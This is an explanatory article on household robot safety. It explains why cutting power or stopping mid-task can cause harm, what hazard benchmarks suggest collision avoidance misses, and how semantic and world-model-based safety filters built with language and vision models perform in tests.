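
### When stopping does the harm

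Cutting the power stops a bolted-down arm if its brakes lock the joints, but a robot that balances on two legs may fall. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned in a report in Mint that such a robot "can fall over and crush you". Neura Robotics makes a humanoid that weighs 80 kg. If its centre of mass drops by 70 cm, the fall releases about 550 J, more than 300 times the 1.6 J that ISO/TS 15066 lists for the chest.

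Neura's founder, David Reger, said that after a fault the company's robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. This should reduce the area where it can hit someone, but a person holding on to it would still be in danger. The company Dexmate avoids this problem by putting its robot's arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the centre of mass low.

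An arm can also drop what it holds. If its gripper opens when the power fails, a 2 kg pan that falls 90 cm lands with about 18 J of energy, and hot oil in the pan can cause burns. A gripper that stays closed without power, for example because of a spring, keeps hold of the pan but also of a trapped finger, so the right choice depends on what the gripper is holding.

Stopping halfway through a task can also be dangerous. Suppose a robot arm has opened a gas tap and is about to light the burner when a child walks up. Speed and separation monitoring stops the arm, and unlit gas flows for as long as the child stays nearby. The arm should close the tap before stopping, but the monitoring responds only to distance and speed, so it stops the arm whether or not the tap is open.

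### How many household hazards would a geometric layer catch?

None of the hazard benchmarks discussed here counts this directly. Two of them sort their cases finely enough for a rough estimate.

*ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 909 test cases built from accident reports and safety guidance. Of these, 105 involve impact or falling and 64 involve crushing or pinching, which together make up 18.6 percent. The other 740 involve dangers such as heat, electricity, chemicals, pressure and radiation. A geometric layer could probably prevent less than 18.6 percent of the cases, because some of the impact or falling cases may involve falling objects that the robot never hits.

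These figures do not measure how often accidents happen. The cases draw on 350 records, 308 from standards and guidance and only 42 from incident reports. Only 273 of the cases are set in homes, and the rest are in laboratories and factories.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, compiled 402 household scenarios in which an ordinary request hides a danger. Spills account for 25.5 percent, fire for 12.6 percent and poisoning for 8.1 percent, so at least 46 percent would give a geometric layer little or no warning. Breakage and dropping add 16.4 percent, and a barrier filter could prevent only the part caused by collisions. A language model wrote the scenarios and experts checked them, so the percentages don't measure how often these hazards occur in real homes. Still, both benchmarks suggest that perfect collision avoidance would leave a large share of household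 hazards unaddressed.

A model that watches the robot on video might catch some of the harms that distance and force limits miss. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 438 simulated or AI-generated videos of household robots about to cause harm. A warning counted as well timed if it came after the movement towards danger became visible, but at least 200 ms before the harm became unavoidable.

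InternVL3.5-8B, the model with the best overall score, flagged 97 percent of the videos. Every video contained a hazard, so a model that always raised the alarm would have flagged all of them. InternVL3.5-8B gave a well-timed warning in only 22 percent of them, and in 54 percent it raised the alarm before there was any visible danger. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave a well-timed warning in 14 percent of the videos.

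Pu and colleagues' own system uses a small model to screen the video and a larger one to examine doubtful cases. It gave a well-timed warning in 15 percent of the videos and took 3.1 seconds on average, during which an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 78 cm. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better, but a monitor of this kind needs faster and better answers.

### Physical and semantic safety, scored separately

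*LIBERO-Safety* tests the two kinds of safety separately, across 75 simulated tasks. Four suites of 15 tasks each cover physical safety: grasping objects in the right place, working with a simulated person, avoiding clutter on a table, and avoiding hands that hold objects in mid-air. The simulator monitors contacts and gripper force, and a violation ends the episode as a failure.

The fifth suite covers semantic safety. A model receives a still picture and an instruction and must decide whether the action is safe. The table shows how often two models built for robot reasoning refused hazardous instructions.

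| Type of instruction | RoboBrain2.0 | RynnBrain-CoP |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 80% | 56% |
| Harmless wording that hides a physical danger | 40% | 72% |
| Danger that depends on subtle features of the scene | 20% | 36% |

Both models refused only a minority of the subtlest instructions, which are probably the most like everyday accidents. Each row covers only five tasks, with ten trials each. The rates also count only hazardous instructions, so a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. The researchers therefore built a second set that mixes in harmless requests.

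In the physical part of the benchmark, avoiding collisions did not ensure that the robot did the right thing. After training on collision-free demonstrations, π0.5 completed 51.3 percent of the hardest tasks with hands in mid-air and collided in 10.0 percent, so most of its failures involved no collision. Across the benchmark, policies also made stable, collision-free grasps of the wrong object, which in a kitchen could be the medicine box.

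No model was tested on both parts of the benchmark, so the benchmark does not show how often a robot that passes the physical tests would cause semantic harm. The semantic test also ends before anything moves, so a model can correctly accept a harmless request such as "Bring me the pan" and still make the arm spill the oil on the way.

### Rules derived from what the objects are

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, added such rules to a barrier filter. Their software builds a 3D map from 50 to 200 colour and depth images and labels each object. It then asks a language model, GPT-4o, what would be unsafe near each object, given what the robot is holding. The answers become three kinds of constraint:

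- Places to avoid, such as the space above a laptop when the arm carries water. The software copies the laptop's points upwards beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth surface around them, which the filter then treats like the surface of an obstacle.
- Caution near certain objects. Normally the barrier value h may fall at a rate of up to h². In the cautious mode the limit is h²/4, so the hand approaches a quarter as fast.
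- Limits on rotation, for example to keep a cup upright. The filter adds a penalty for turning the hand.

An operator steered a Franka arm through eight combinations of scene and held object, five times each. The table shows the average share of time the arm broke at least one constraint in the five combinations where a purely geometric filter was not enough.

| Held object | Scene | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
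|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup of water | Books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Cup of water | Laptop and books | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Lit candle | Laptop and books | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Lit candle | Balloons and paper towel | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Knife | Balloons and paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The geometric filter hardly helped when the arm held a candle near balloons, because the arm can hold a flame under a balloon without touching it. The semantic filter also worked with learned policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurized spray can on a stove.

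The zeros in the last column mean only that the arm obeyed the constraints the system generated, which may have been incomplete. On a test set of more than 50 constraints, GPT-4o found 99 percent of the correct ones, but only 60 percent of those it proposed were correct. The incorrect constraints restrict the arm needlessly, which is safer than missing a constraint. The researchers adjusted the prompt until they were satisfied with its accuracy on a validation set, so the model may miss more constraints in unfamiliar kitchens.

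Each object gets the closest label from a fixed list, the categories of the ScanNet200 dataset. The charging cable would therefore get a label even if none fits, and GPT-4o would reason about the wrong object. The filter would still keep the robot from touching the cable, because its collision constraints use the measured points.

The system also needs the right description of the load, since "pan" and "pan of hot oil" could lead to different rules. Even with the right description, the limit on rotation is only a penalty that the filter weighs against the command. The penalty reduced the median turning speed by 75 percent, but a pan that tilts slowly still spills. In the experiments, nothing moved except the arm and what it carried.

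### Learning what a spill looks like

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a filter on camera images of the failure itself. The filter uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after a given action. An encoder first compresses the images into a set of numbers called the latent state, z. A second network, the failure classifier, gives each state a score ℓ(z), which is negative if the image shows a failure such as spilled sweets. The filter then learns a safety value V:

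V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over all actions of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the state that the world model predicts after the action. V is negative if the current state is a failure or if every possible action leads to one. The second case matters because a spill can become unavoidable before it is visible. Once the arm has jerked the closed end of an open bag upwards, slowing down no longer helps. If the value predicted for the next step falls below a threshold, a trained safety policy takes over from the task policy.

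The researchers tested the filter on a Franka arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. They paired the filter with a deliberately bad policy, which had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill from 11 of 15 to 4 of 15, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out. It did not make a good policy worse, as that policy lost a single sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

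The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two of the three kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognized the new bags as similar, but that the world model had never learned how they behave. They state that the filter protects only against outcomes that the world model can predict, and that it has no formal guarantee because its learned parts can make errors. Protecting the pan would probably require training data that includes spilled liquid, and water might not be a good enough substitute for hot oil.

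Much larger models leave out harmful outcomes too. Lai and colleagues tested six video generators that researchers can use as simulators. The best, Google's Veo 3.1, showed the full sequence from the starting scene to the documented harm in 13.3 percent of cases, even counting only the best of eight videos. Several models rendered frozen food dropping into hot oil as ordinary cooking, so a filter that relied on such a prediction would let the arm drop the food.

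Later work addresses some of these limits. The original filter must be retrained for each new constraint, whereas *AnySafe* (2025) accepts, while the robot is running, an image of the outcome to avoid. It learns to do this from images in the world model's training data, so outcomes missing from that data probably remain a problem. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the predicted state with the one the camera then shows. If the predictions have been wrong, the filter considers a wider range of possible states and acts on the worst of them. This could help with a stiff bag if the error shows up before the sweets fall.

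Making a latent safety filter more cautious doesn't help if its encoder has discarded the relevant information. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe and an unsafe state can then have the same latent state, so the filter makes the same decision for both. For example, a glass-ceramic hob that was switched off a minute ago may look just like a cold one to a colour camera. If the filter lets the arm put a plastic bowl on the cold hob, it would also let it put one on the hot hob.
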